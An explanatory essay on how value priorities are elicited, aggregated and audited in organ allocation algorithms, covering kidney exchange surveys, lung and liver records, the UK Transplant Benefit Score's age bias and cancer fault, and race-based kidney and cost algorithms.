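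The model also can't distinguish disagreement between people about values from the inconsistency that appears when one person is asked the same question repeatedly. A result of 80 percent for X could mean that a fifth of people firmly prefer Y, or that everybody picks Y one time in five.

To rank new patients, researchers usually score them with a weighted sum of their features, using fitted weights. This assumes that each feature always counts by the same amount, but many of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed did not reason that way. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) builds models from the thresholds and shortcuts those people described. These models predicted choices between kidney patients at least as accurately as every alternative in the comparison, so a developer need not give up accuracy to get closer to how people reason.

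### The kidney exchange experiment

Freedman and colleagues took the method from their survey through to a simulated kidney exchange. They described patients by age, drinking and skin cancer, with two values for each, which makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Each of the 289 respondents judged all 28 pairs, for a total of 8,092 comparisons.

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other illness | Share of comparisons won | Fitted value |
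|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One drink a month | None | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | None | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | One drink a month | None | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | None | 24% | 0.011 |
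| 70 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

Each patient's fitted value is e raised to their Bradley-Terry score, scaled so that the top patient's value is 1. The predicted probability of choosing one patient over another is the first patient's value divided by the sum of both values. For the top patient and the second, whose value is 0.236, this is 1 / 1.236, or 81 percent.

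Freedman and colleagues also fitted a version in which the score depends only on the three features. Being 70 lowers the score by 2.42, heavy drinking by 2.03 and skin cancer by 1.23, so drinking and cancer together lower it more than being 70 does. Their printed table appears to list these results against the wrong patients, because the features do not combine consistently as printed. The figures here come from matching the results to patients in order of profile number.

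The researchers used the eight values only to break ties. Their respondents had never said whether two young patients should count for more than three old ones, so the values could not justify reducing the number of transplants. The matching program first finds the largest number of patients who can get a kidney, without considering their profiles. Among the solutions that help that many, it then picks the one whose patients have the highest total value. For example, one patient and donor might be able to swap with either of two other pairs but not both. The program would then use the values from the survey to choose which of the two other patients gets a kidney.

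In 20 simulations of five years each, the original program and the adjusted one both found matches for about 62 percent of pairs. The original matched all eight kinds of patient at about the same rate, while the adjusted one matched the most popular kind nearly twice as often as the least popular. Under the adjusted program, the three kinds at the top of the table were matched more often than before, and the three at the bottom less often.

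Nearly all of this change fell on pairs in which the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB. Type O patients can take kidneys only from type O donors, and AB donors can give only to AB patients, so these pairs have few possible swaps and often compete for the same one. Other pairs found matches at about the same high rate under both programs. A 70-year-old heavy drinker with blood type A and a type O donor would have had almost the same chance of a kidney under the new priorities, while an otherwise identical patient with type O blood could have missed out on one because of them. Freedman and colleagues took no position on whether this counts for or against using such priorities, but it means that almost all the harm fell on people who were already hard to match.

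The simulated matches hardly changed when the researchers replaced the original values with numbers that kept the same order but fell in tiny equal steps, from 1 for the top patient to 0.993 for the bottom one. This is probably because most ties were a choice between one patient and another, where only the order matters. The sizes can matter when two groups of patients compete. Under the original values, the top and bottom patients together outweigh the second and third (1.003 to 0.339), but under the equal steps the second and third outweigh them (1.997 to 1.993). Such cases seem to have been too rare to affect the totals.

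The fitted weights on features matter because they produce the order of patients. If the weight on age were half as large, a 70-year-old with no other problem would move just ahead of a 30-year-old with skin cancer. When a single organ goes to the patient at the top of a list, any set of scores with the same order gives the same result, but a small change in a feature's weight can change who is at the top.

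Freedman and colleagues presented this as a proof of concept and advised against using their numbers in a real exchange. A real system would need finer age categories than "30" and "70", and the people setting priorities would need medical advice, for instance about the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission.

### Reading priorities from past decisions

A developer might skip the survey and infer priorities from institutions' past decisions, since the records are plentiful and concern real patients. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) tried this in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*. Their setting was about the easiest possible, because a known rule had produced every ranking.

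They took 6,466 match runs for lungs from adult donors in 2018, with an average of 402 candidates each. Their model extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to whole lists by treating a ranking as a series of choices: one candidate out of everybody, then one out of those who remain, and so on. The result was a points score:

score = (0.040 × Lung Allocation Score) − (0.007 × nautical miles from the donor) + adjustments for blood type and age.

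A Lung Allocation Score 25 points higher counted as much as being 143 nautical miles closer to the donor. Having the donor's exact blood type, rather than just a compatible one, counted as much as being 288 nautical miles closer.

The fitted score reproduced the real rankings well. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.80, so roughly 90 percent of pairs of candidates came out in the same order. But the errors were systematic, because a fixed number of points per mile cannot reproduce the old zone boundaries. In an example from Stewart and colleagues, a candidate with a Lung Allocation Score of 90 at 251 nautical miles received a fitted score of 2.85, and one with a Lung Allocation Score of 50 at 200 nautical miles received 1.61, but the real rule ranked the second candidate first. The old rule gave distance no weight within a zone and gave nearer zones absolute priority, so the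 fitted weight of 0.007 points per mile is a blend that does not accurately describe either part of the rule.

Summaries of such a model can mislead too. The model's coefficients reproduce the estimate that distance carried 81 percent of the weight under the old lung rule. That figure comes from comparing the largest effect each factor could have, and the largest distance in the data was 4,415 nautical miles. If the furthest candidate had been 1,000 nautical miles away, the same coefficients would have given distance 48 percent of the weight.

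Stewart and colleagues caution that the value judgements they inferred may not be the ones policy makers intended. They saw their score mainly as a way to show the transplant community how far the existing rule was from the priorities the community wanted. That is a sensible use of records, and it doesn't require treating the past as a model to copy.

Priorities can also change while the records accumulate. Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, studied US liver transplants from 1995 to 2020. A contextual bandit is a problem in which someone makes repeated choices with incomplete knowledge and learns from the results. The inverse problem is to infer what that person believed at each point from the choices they made. For each liver, the researchers treated the patients on the waiting list as the options and the recipient as the choice. They scored patients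 on eight features, such as age and blood tests, and let the weight given to each feature change gradually over the years.

Two of the blood tests, creatinine and a measure of clotting called INR, were among the least important features in 2000. They gained importance over the following years, lost some towards the end of the decade, and rose again from 2015. These changes fit the history of allocation policy, though the method had no information about it. In 2002 the United States adopted a severity score called MELD, which gives heavy weight to both tests. Doctors then obtained more and more exception points for patients whose illness the tests did not capture, such as those with liver cancer. In 2015 a cap on those points took effect.

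Hüyük and colleagues offer this as a way for policy makers to check whether a new rule changed practice, and the match with history supports that use. The match also shows why the weights are hard to read as anyone's values. Blood tests could have become less important in the model even if doctors cared as much about urgency as before, because the eight features did not include exception points. When a cancer patient received a liver because of those points, the model could account for the decision only by giving blood tests less weight.

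The data also mix the national ranking with hospitals' refusals. If a hospital turns down a liver for the first patient on the list because its surgeon is busy or the liver is too large, a model trained only on who received each liver will treat that patient as having had low priority.

Suppose that in 100 cases the candidates for a lung were an urgent patient far away and a stable patient nearby, and the nearby patient received it 80 times. Bradley-Terry would put the nearby patient ahead by 1.39 in log-odds. But in 75 of those cases no flight was available, so the lung could only go to the nearby patient. In the 25 cases where there was a real choice, the distant patient received it 20 times, so the people deciding preferred the urgent patient by the same margin. The lack of flights reversed the apparent priority, and more records of the same kind would only make the wrong answer look more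 certain.

Recording flights would solve that problem, but habit and bias are harder to record. If coordinators routinely call a hospital because it accepts quickly, its patients will appear to deserve priority. If doctors refer poorer patients late or not at all, some of those patients will never be among the options, and no analysis of who was chosen from the list can reveal that. A developer who trains on such records has to use something other than the records to decide which patterns reflect a priority that someone would defend.

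### Combining three judges

Even if a developer avoids these problems and has a good model of what each person values, the people still disagree. For example, suppose three judges are comparing two patients. Patient A scores 1 for urgency and 0 for benefit, and patient B scores 0 for urgency and 1 for benefit.

| | Weight on urgency | Weight on benefit | Score for A | Score for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
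| Judge 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | A |
| Judge 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | B |
| Judge 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | B |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | A |

The averaged weights put A first, although two of the three judges would choose B. Judge 1 prefers A by a full point, while the others prefer B by only 0.2 each, so one large preference outweighs two small ones. The weights show only how each judge trades urgency against benefit, not how strongly the judge feels. Judge 1 may have a simple view and hold it casually, so the idea that strong feelings should count for more does not justify the result.

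A vote on each case would give the organ to B. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed such a system for self-driving cars that cannot avoid a crash. They used 18 million pairwise comparisons from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website, fitted a separate set of weights for each visitor, and planned to have the fitted models vote on new dilemmas.

A car has a fraction of a second to act, too little time to hold a vote among a million models, so the researchers averaged everyone's weights into a single model in advance. They proved that, under their assumptions, applying any common voting rule to the averaged model would select the option with the highest score. They then compared the averaged model's choices with the results of votes drawn from the individual models in 3,000 dilemmas. The choices matched 98.2 percent of the time with two options and 95.1 percent with ten.

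That is close agreement, but the three-judge case is one of the mismatches, and an overall percentage does not show whether the mismatches fall mainly on one kind of patient. Organ allocation doesn't need the same speed, because a computer has ample time during a match run to count the votes of a few thousand models. Voting also works when one person's model is a weighted sum and another's is a list of thresholds, which nobody can average.

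Its drawback appears when there are more than two patients. A common voting rule, the Borda count, gives each patient one point for every other patient whom a voter ranks lower. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, half the voters rank five options X, U, V, Y, W, and the other half rank them Y, W, X, U, V. With one voter from each half, X beats Y by 6 points to 5. If U and V drop out, Y beats X by 3 to 2. On a waiting list, Y would then get the organ because two patients who were not going to receive it had left, although nobody had changed their mind about X and Y. Averaged weights avoid this because a patient's score does not depend on who else is waiting, which makes their results much easier to explain to the patient who comes second.

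A third approach keeps the disagreement and chooses among the views at random. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) reuses the survey of 289 people but estimates a distribution of weights rather than a single set. Whenever a new patient and donor join the simulated exchange, the program draws one set of weights from this distribution and uses it to value each possible transplant of that donor's kidney. As before, these priorities never reduce the number of transplants.

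Freedman ranked the eight kinds of patient by each set of drawn weights and recorded the recipient's place in that ranking. The average place was 3.24 with sampling, 3.66 with a single set of values and 4.06 when the program ignored profiles. All three versions matched about 62 percent of patients. Sampling also softened the effect on unpopular patients, whose chances were between those under the other two methods.

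The improvement in average place is weak evidence, because the sampling program was graded on the same drawn weights it used to choose matches. The milder effect on unpopular patients is more informative. Under a single ranking, the less popular of two patients loses every tie, while sampling gives that patient some chance whenever a draw favours them.

Drawing weights at random has two drawbacks. Patients in the same position can receive different treatment, and many of the Swiss respondents who rated lotteries unfair would probably dislike this one. The program can also draw weights that no respondent holds, because it models views as a bell curve. If half the population cared only about urgency and half only about benefit, many draws would fall between the two groups, where nobody's views lie. Drawing an actual respondent's weights would prevent that, but one person's unusual views would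 sometimes decide who receives a kidney.

### What averaging does to minorities

In the three-judge case, averaging produced the outcome the minority wanted. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines what averaging does over many cases, assuming that the population is split into a majority and a minority and that everyone within each group agrees.

Their argument treats each set of weights as an arrow on a graph, with urgency along one axis and benefit along the other. If the differences between patients are equally likely to point in any direction, the share of pairs on which two people disagree equals the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees. Judge 1's arrow is 56 degrees from the other judges' arrows, so Judge 1 disagrees with them on 31 percent of pairs. The averaged arrow lies between the majority's arrow and the minority's,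 and if it is halfway between them, the minority wins half of the disputed pairs.

Feffer and colleagues give every arrow the same length before averaging, and they find that the minority then wins a smaller share of disputed cases than its share of the population. The shortfall grows as the angle between the groups' arrows widens. By their formula, a minority of 30 percent wins 28 percent of disputed cases when the arrows are 60 degrees apart, 21 percent at 120 degrees, 13 percent at 150, and none at 180, where the groups want exactly opposite things.

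The same calculation allows a comparison of the methods on the three judges.

| Method | Who gets the organ | Share of disputed cases that Judge 1 wins over time |
|---|---|---|
| Average the weights as stated | A | 40% |
| Average after giving the arrows equal length | A | 32% |
| Take the median of each weight | B | 0% |
| Vote on each case | B | 0% |
| Pick one judge at random each time | B, two times in three | 33% |

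Whether Judge 1 wins more or less than a third of the disputed cases depends on whether we make the weights add up to 1 or make the arrows equally long. The table also shows that a single example can't settle which method is fair, because Judge 1 wins the case of A and B under both kinds of averaging but loses most disputes under both.

People may also misreport their views. Judges 2 and 3 actually weigh urgency at 0.4 and benefit at 0.6. If they report 0.1 and 0.9, the average becomes 0.4 and 0.6, exactly what they wanted, and B gets the organ. Feffer and colleagues prove that a majority can always do this, whatever the minority reports. If both sides keep adjusting their reports, they may reach a point where neither can gain by changing its report, and the majority then wins every dispute. No such point exists when the groups are nearly opposed and close in size.

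Paid survey respondents have little reason to go to this trouble, but hospitals and patient groups do have a reason, and public exercises like the one for lungs invite them to take part. It is harder to exaggerate when comparing pairs of patients than when stating weights directly, but a determined group could still coordinate its answers.

Using the median of each weight discourages individuals from exaggerating, but with two groups it adopts the majority's weights. Picking a person at random gives the minority its exact share on average, and nobody gains by lying, since the program might act on anyone's answer. Economists have long objected that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everybody except the person picked. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) points out that no proportional rule for a series of votes can prevent strategic misreporting.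 Random choice avoids this problem only because it is proportional on average, with no guarantee for any particular run of cases.

In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) give the most direct reply to Feffer and colleagues by proposing a different average, the angular mean. This is the arrow that minimises the average squared angle to everyone's arrows. For the three judges, it lies 37.5 degrees from Judge 1's arrow, which gives Judge 1 exactly a third of the disputed cases. Baharav and colleagues prove that, with any number of groups, a group making up a given share of the population will agree with at least that share of the pairwise rankings in the long run. The angular mean is still one fixed set of weights that a committee can publish.

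Their guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it counts pairs nobody disputes. Judge 1 agrees with the other two on about 69 percent of all pairs, so even a rule that always followed the other two would easily meet the one-third standard. Baharav and colleagues found a similar result in three real survey datasets, where people's views were fairly similar and every method they tried passed. The angular mean did substantially better than ordinary averaging only after they selected respondents to increase disagreement. A method that can adjust its rankings from one batch of decisions to the next did better still, but it has no fixed weights to publish.

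When two groups hold opposite views, the angular mean gives each its share of agreement, but in an odd way. Suppose 70 percent of people want the young first, 30 percent want the old first, and nobody cares about anything else. The angular mean then lies 54 degrees from the majority's arrow. It can get there only by giving weight to some other feature, and that feature ends up with more weight than age. The minority gets its share of agreement effectively at random.

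Both papers also assume that patients differ in every direction equally often, but in practice more urgent candidates often have a worse outlook after surgery. The guarantee also gives every pair on a list equal weight. An organ usually goes to someone near the top, so a group could agree with most of a 400-person ranking and still be overruled on nearly every organ it cared about. A developer should therefore measure each group's share on past match runs, counting only the candidates who had a realistic chance of an offer.

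Some views also don't seem to deserve a proportional share. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) contrasts moral questions with a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess came very close. Averaging worked there because the ox had a true weight and people's errors cancelled out. Averaging can also cancel out careless answers about kidneys, but it preserves a prejudice that most people share, and a proportional method would preserve one that only a few hold. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula can reconcile conflicting values by itself, and they recommend letting people argue before anyone combines their answers. For the three judges, that would mean asking Judge 1 why benefit should count for nothing, which might change the weights before anyone averages them.

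## Checking survival predictions for priorities nobody chose

People use weights and votes to set priorities deliberately. A prediction model can add priorities that nobody discussed, because someone has to choose what it predicts and how far ahead. The best-documented case is the Transplant Benefit Score, which ranks most adults waiting for a liver in the UK. Its designers wanted livers to go to the patients whose lives they would extend most, and the policy states no preference between younger and older adults. Yet older patients get far higher scores than younger patients with equally severe liver disease.

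### What the score calculates

In November 2013 NHSBT set up a working group to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it. A year later the group recommended ranking patients by benefit. Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* how the developers built one model of survival on the list and another of survival after a transplant. The developers then simulated allocation for patients whose data had not been used to build the models, ranking them by the first model alone, the second alone, and the two combined. The combined ranking gave the fewest deaths and the most life-years, and the scheme began in March 2018.

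For each liver, the computer works out for every eligible patient

score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant.

No score can be higher than 1,826, the number of days in five years. The current version uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, type of disease, several blood tests and, for people with liver cancer, the number and size of the tumours. It also uses six facts about the donor, including age, cause of death and diabetes.

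The scheme also contains a priority that anyone can see. Some patients have "variant syndromes", such as an itch so severe that they can't sleep or work, which may not shorten their lives much. When a liver reaches the ordinary adult list, the computer gives it a 10 percent chance of going to a separate list for these patients, ranked by waiting time. NHSBT based the 10 percent on these patients' share of new registrations. A patient can see this figure and argue that it should be 15 percent, but the policy gives no such figure for age.

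### How age affects the score

In 2024 researchers in Edinburgh measured the effect of age. They started with 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit had assessed since 2002. Of these, 1,808 had complete data and disease severe enough to qualify for the UK waiting list. The researchers combined these records with representative synthetic data and calculated what the score would predict.

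| Median | Ages 25 to 49 | Age 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD, a score based on blood tests) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by the UK severity score, and nearly so by the European and American scores, but the older group's median benefit score was almost twice as high. Three quarters of the younger patients had benefit scores below about 1,095, while three quarters of the older patients had scores above about 1,116.

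Nearly all of the gap comes from the forecast without a transplant, which differs by 598 days between the groups, while the forecast with a transplant differs by 26 days. (The medians don't subtract exactly, because the median of a difference is not the difference of the medians.) Some older patients with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, could reach a score likely to bring an offer, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. The American and continental European schemes that the researchers used for comparison did not rank patients by age.

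The Edinburgh figures show that younger patients had to be much sicker than older ones to score high enough for priority. They also show that very ill younger patients could reach that score, although a Birmingham liver specialist told the Financial Times in 2023 that nobody under 45 could, however ill.

The forecast of survival without a transplant may still be right. Older people may die sooner than younger ones with the same blood results, and a severity score based on blood tests alone would miss that. After the scheme began, death rates on the waiting list evened out across ages, which fits the idea that older patients had been at greater risk under the old system. But the Edinburgh researchers warn that biases in the waiting-list data may distort the forecasts.

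The forecast with a transplant has a different problem. It makes the two groups look alike because the formula stops counting at five years. A 30-year-old who would live another 40 years after the operation and a 65-year-old who would live another 12 both count as living five more years.

### Choosing a time horizon

The developers chose five years because data for that period were readily available and longer follow-up was not. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote that explanation. They also quote a patient group's warning from 2015, three years before the scheme began. The group wrote that the cap would underestimate what younger patients gain, and that the model did not count the extra years lost when a younger patient dies. NHSBT's process therefore did elicit the objection. Narayanan and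 colleagues could not establish why nobody acted on it, and suggest the developers may not have realised how large the effect would be.

Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 33 with one, and a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 13 with. Even if both forecasts are exact, which patient gains more from a transplant depends on how many years ahead the system counts survival.

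| Years counted | Gain for the 30-year-old | Gain for the 65-year-old | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 65-year-old |
| 10 | 7 | 9 | 65-year-old |
| 15 | 12 | 12 | Tie |
| 20 | 17 | 12 | 30-year-old |
| No limit | 30 | 12 | 30-year-old |

Doubling the horizon to ten years changes nothing here, because both patients would still outlive the limit after a transplant. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups asked for more emphasis on years beyond the five-year cap, so a modest extension might disappoint them. With real forecasts, the change would be more gradual because some older patients would die between the fifth and tenth years, but it could still be small.

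A much longer horizon also has drawbacks. Fewer patients have been followed for 20 years, and those patients had their operations under older medical practice. Experts also disagree about how well survival after a transplant can be forecast. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* calls accurate prediction possible, while the British Liver Trust tells patients that it is difficult. Counting every year would not be neutral about age either, because it would give the 30-year-old a lead of 18 years, which many older patients would regard as discrimination. Since any horizon favours some patients over others, a committee should choose it as deliberately as it chooses a weight.

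The UK score counts survival only over five years, which largely defeated the goal chosen for it. Narayanan and colleagues point out that about 85 percent of recipients survive that long, so expected survival with a transplant is roughly four and a half years for most groups of patients and hardly affects the ranking. The score therefore mostly measures need. In BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, NHSBT's chief nurse answered younger patients' complaints by saying that the system must prevent deaths on the list and "transplant those who are most in need". Putting need first is reasonable, but the working group had recommended a different priority.

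Narayanan and colleagues also argue that predictive formulas push institutions towards utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total good, because that is easier to calculate than what people deserve. The liver score is a poor example by their own analysis, because a formula that ranks people by how soon they will die is closer to a rule of rescue, even if its designers had life-years in mind. They are more convincing in their broader complaint that a formula that looks technical can let a committee agree without ever debating the values in it.

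### When a cancer diagnosis lowers the score

The score's second fault was one of forecasting rather than values. In the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, patients with liver cancer rarely received livers through it. They were 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or become too ill.

Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, looked for the cause by running the formula on simulated patients with chronic liver disease, then on the same patients with cancer added. Adding cancer made an offer less likely, because the formula predicted better survival without a transplant for patients with cancer. A small tumour multiplied the predicted survival by about 2.1, and a large one by about 1.5.

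The formula used separate equations for patients with and without cancer, fitted to different groups of people. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer group may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Raj and colleagues, who defend the score, replied in *The Lancet*. According to a reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay, Raj and colleagues pointed out that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. The more stable livers may explain why the data looked as they did. The poor results after early transplants are a reason to delay some transplants, but they concern survival after the operation. Neither point explains why the same person should be expected to live longer without a transplant once a tumour appears.

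Narayanan and colleagues compare this with a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma at low risk of complications. Those patients did have a low rate of complications in the data, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Using the model to decide who needed intensive care would have taken away the treatment that lowered their risk. Waiting-list forecasts have the same weakness, since they are based on data from patients whom doctors selected and treated under earlier rules.

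Both faults arose in ordinary regression models, whose coefficients people can read, but the cancer problem appeared only when someone compared the results of two sets of equations for one patient. A developer who promises an interpretable prediction model therefore still has to test what it does.

### Deaths on the list and waiting times

Supporters of the scheme can cite Allen and colleagues, who report that in its first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell, survival from the time of listing improved, and survival after transplant did not decline.

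The longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, a monitoring report from October 2025, compares yearly groups of patients before and after the change.

| | Before the scheme | Since it began |
|---|---|---|
| Died or became too ill within one year of joining the list | 10 to 11% | 6 to 12% |
| Died or became too ill within two years | 12 to 14% | 9 to 14% |

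The best years were clearly better than before, and the worst were about the same or slightly worse. Bad years may be due to the pandemic, when several transplant centres closed for a time, rather than the score. The score may not fully explain the good years either, because NHSBT moved from regional to national offering on the day the score was introduced, and that alone could have helped very ill patients in regions with few livers. Survival at 90 days and one year after transplant did not change significantly.

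These results counter the claim that the scheme increased deaths overall, but they don't fully answer younger patients' objections. BBC News reported that people aged 26 to 39 used to wait 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than people over 60, and that the gap had since grown to 156 days. Counting deaths gives the same weight to a death at 30 as to one at 65, so it doesn't address the objection that the younger patient loses more years of life. It also leaves out the harm of waiting. One patient in the joint submission, who had a transplant at 39 after more than three years on the list, said that by the second year they were too ill to do anything but nap on the sofa.

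### The review

NHSBT reviewed the scheme in 2025 and presented draft recommendations to patients and charities at two webinars that September, as PSC Support announced. According to the charity's response, the main recommendations included the needs-based score that counts quality of life and standard extra points for certain diagnoses. Cancer patients and those with variant syndromes would also join a single system, and age would no longer enter the score as an "unadjusted variable".

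NHS Blood and Transplant put Ian Rowe, a co-author of the letter on cancer patients, in joint charge of implementing the completed review's recommendations. Its statisticians were already studying what effects these would have, according to its *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025).

A score openly based on need would partly align the written goal with what the formula already does, and patients would know which priority they were debating. Removing age is riskier, because if older people die sooner than younger ones with the same blood results, a score without age will underestimate their need, and more of them may die waiting. The president of the British Transplantation Society told BBC News, as a general point, that any adjustment in favour of one group will disadvantage another.

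*Optimizing Liver Transplant Allocation for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* describes an American benefit score for liver cancer whose developers deliberately excluded age, sex and race after finding that these barely changed the ranking. That finding doesn't apply to the UK score, where age changes the ranking a great deal.

As another remedy, Narayanan and colleagues suggest limiting the age distribution of recipients and optimising the formula within those limits. This separates the forecast from the priority, so statisticians could make the survival estimates as accurate as possible while a committee decided in public how much to favour youth. NHSBT did something similar for hearts in December 2026, when it announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult donor hearts. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026)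 reports that the old rule had placed children behind adults for any heart from a donor aged 16 or over, and that children were waiting five times longer. The old heart priority was no better than the liver score's, but doctors and families could read it in the rule and campaign against it.

### Kidney function and the cost of care

The problem with the liver score came from how far ahead the model forecast and whose data it was trained on. In two American cases, a hidden priority entered through an input and through the choice of what to predict.

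The race term in kidney function estimates, a single multiplier, delayed the start of waiting time for some Black patients. The formula that many laboratories used from 2009 multiplied a Black patient's estimated kidney function by 1.159. Before dialysis, waiting time can start once the estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate was 18 without the race term would get 18 × 1.159 = 20.9 with it, so waiting time could not start until the unadjusted estimate fell to about 17.3.

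The formula's developers included race because Black participants in their studies had, on average, better measured kidney function than others with the same blood test result. They were trying to estimate kidney function accurately, and the estimate affected patients' priority only when an allocation rule set a threshold for it. After barring the use of race in the formula, the OPTN required hospitals to identify the Black patients it had affected and restore their lost waiting time. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that more than 14,300 candidates had received corrections, averaging two years.

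Inker and colleagues, who published the replacement formula in 2021, found that it typically underestimates Black patients' kidney function by 3.6 units and overestimates other patients' by 3.9. The old formula overestimated Black patients' function by 3.7 units and other patients' by only 0.5. Underestimating a patient's kidney function helps them join a waiting list, while overestimating it delays them. The change therefore partly redistributed the errors, and deciding who should bear them is not only a question of accuracy.

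The second case is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), which Narayanan and colleagues call a classic on choosing the wrong target. Without using race, the algorithm predicted what each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that people who need more care cost more.

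But health systems spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were equally ill. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same predicted cost, and had to be sicker to qualify for help. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those whom the algorithm selected automatically, and would have made up 46.5 percent if patients with the same score had been equally ill. The cost forecasts were about as accurate for Black patients as for white patients, so checking their accuracy by race would not have revealed the problem. The researchers worked with the manufacturer to change the prediction target to a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent.

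Removing race from the kidney formula corrected its built-in adjustment, but the cost algorithm had no race term to remove. An auditor who only checks the list of inputs for sensitive ones will miss cases like the cost algorithm.

### Checks to run before approving a forecast

The developer should check the target first, because every later test relies on it being right. The developer should write down what the institution wants and, beside it, exactly what the model predicts. For the UK scheme these would be "the most life gained" and "days gained within five years". For the care programme they would be "need for help" and "cost". Where the two differ, the developer can group patients by score and compare them on a more direct measure of the goal, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with illness.

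It also helps to find out which part of a formula determines the ranking. With a benefit score, a developer could give every patient the average predicted survival after a transplant, then repeat a year of past match runs. If the same patients still come first almost every time, the rule ranks by need, even if it is called a benefit score.

To test the time horizon, the developer should repeat the same match runs with limits of five, ten and fifteen years, and with no limit. The developer should then report how often the first offer goes to someone else and how the people who receive it differ in age. If the horizon makes little difference, it is sensible to choose the one with the most reliable forecast. If it makes a large difference, the committee should vote on it after seeing these results.

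Data are missing for different reasons, so finding the gaps takes several separate searches. There is no record of how long transplant recipients would have lived without the organ, and people whom no hospital registered are missing from the data entirely. Patients on the list may also have out-of-date records. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* (2025) explains that the matching run uses the latest information from each hospital. A patient who has worsened since the last update may therefore get too low a score. Comparing the age of records across hospitals would show which hospitals' patients are most disadvantaged.

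Testing with invented patients can reveal faults before launch. Testers should change one fact at a time, such as age, sex or a diagnosis, and have doctors explain any surprising result. Attia and colleagues found the cancer problem this way, but only after the scheme had run for years. Testers should also repeat the tests whenever the software changes. In September 2019 an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change to the liver scheme, which for eight days altered how many patients appeared on its match runs. Rerunning a fixed set of test patients before the update went live would probably have caught the change.

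After launch, the institution needs each group's results for waiting times and quality of life as well as deaths, because there are too few deaths to rely on alone. BBC News counted 69 people who died waiting for a liver in one year. If a tenth of them were under 40, that would be about seven deaths, and chance could easily produce anything from two to twelve. A serious harm to younger patients could therefore go on for years before anyone could detect it from deaths alone.

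Patients can run some of these checks themselves. Sarah Meredith, who was 31 and needed a liver because of cystic fibrosis, asked the health service how the score worked and was repeatedly told she wouldn't understand. She then found an online calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team. She could enter different values and see how much her age counted against her.

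## Asking which results people want and training a policy to reach them

The UK's liver working group wanted donated livers to add as much life as possible, but its formula ranked patients mostly by need. This can happen whenever people choose a rule first and learn only later what it does. Some researchers would instead start by asking people which results they want from the whole system, then have a computer search for a rule that produces those results.

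### Results or patients?

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, argue that asking which of two patients should get an organ confuses means with ends. The ends are results such as longer lives or fewer deaths. Giving the next heart to a particular patient is a means to those ends, and they think a computer is better placed to find the best means. They take the distinction from Dickerson and Sandholm's earlier work on kidney exchange.

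*Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation*, an earlier paper by the same team (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026), shows how sensible choices between patients can produce a poor overall result. In its example, a heart from a type O donor suits two patients, one with type AB blood and one with type O. The AB patient would gain slightly more from it, so anyone who cares about benefit would choose that patient. But the next heart comes from a type A donor, and it goes to waste because the type O patient can't use it. The total benefit is 10, whereas giving the first heart to the type O patient and the second to the AB patient would have produced 19. Nobody could see this by comparing the two patients, because it depends on which hearts arrive later.

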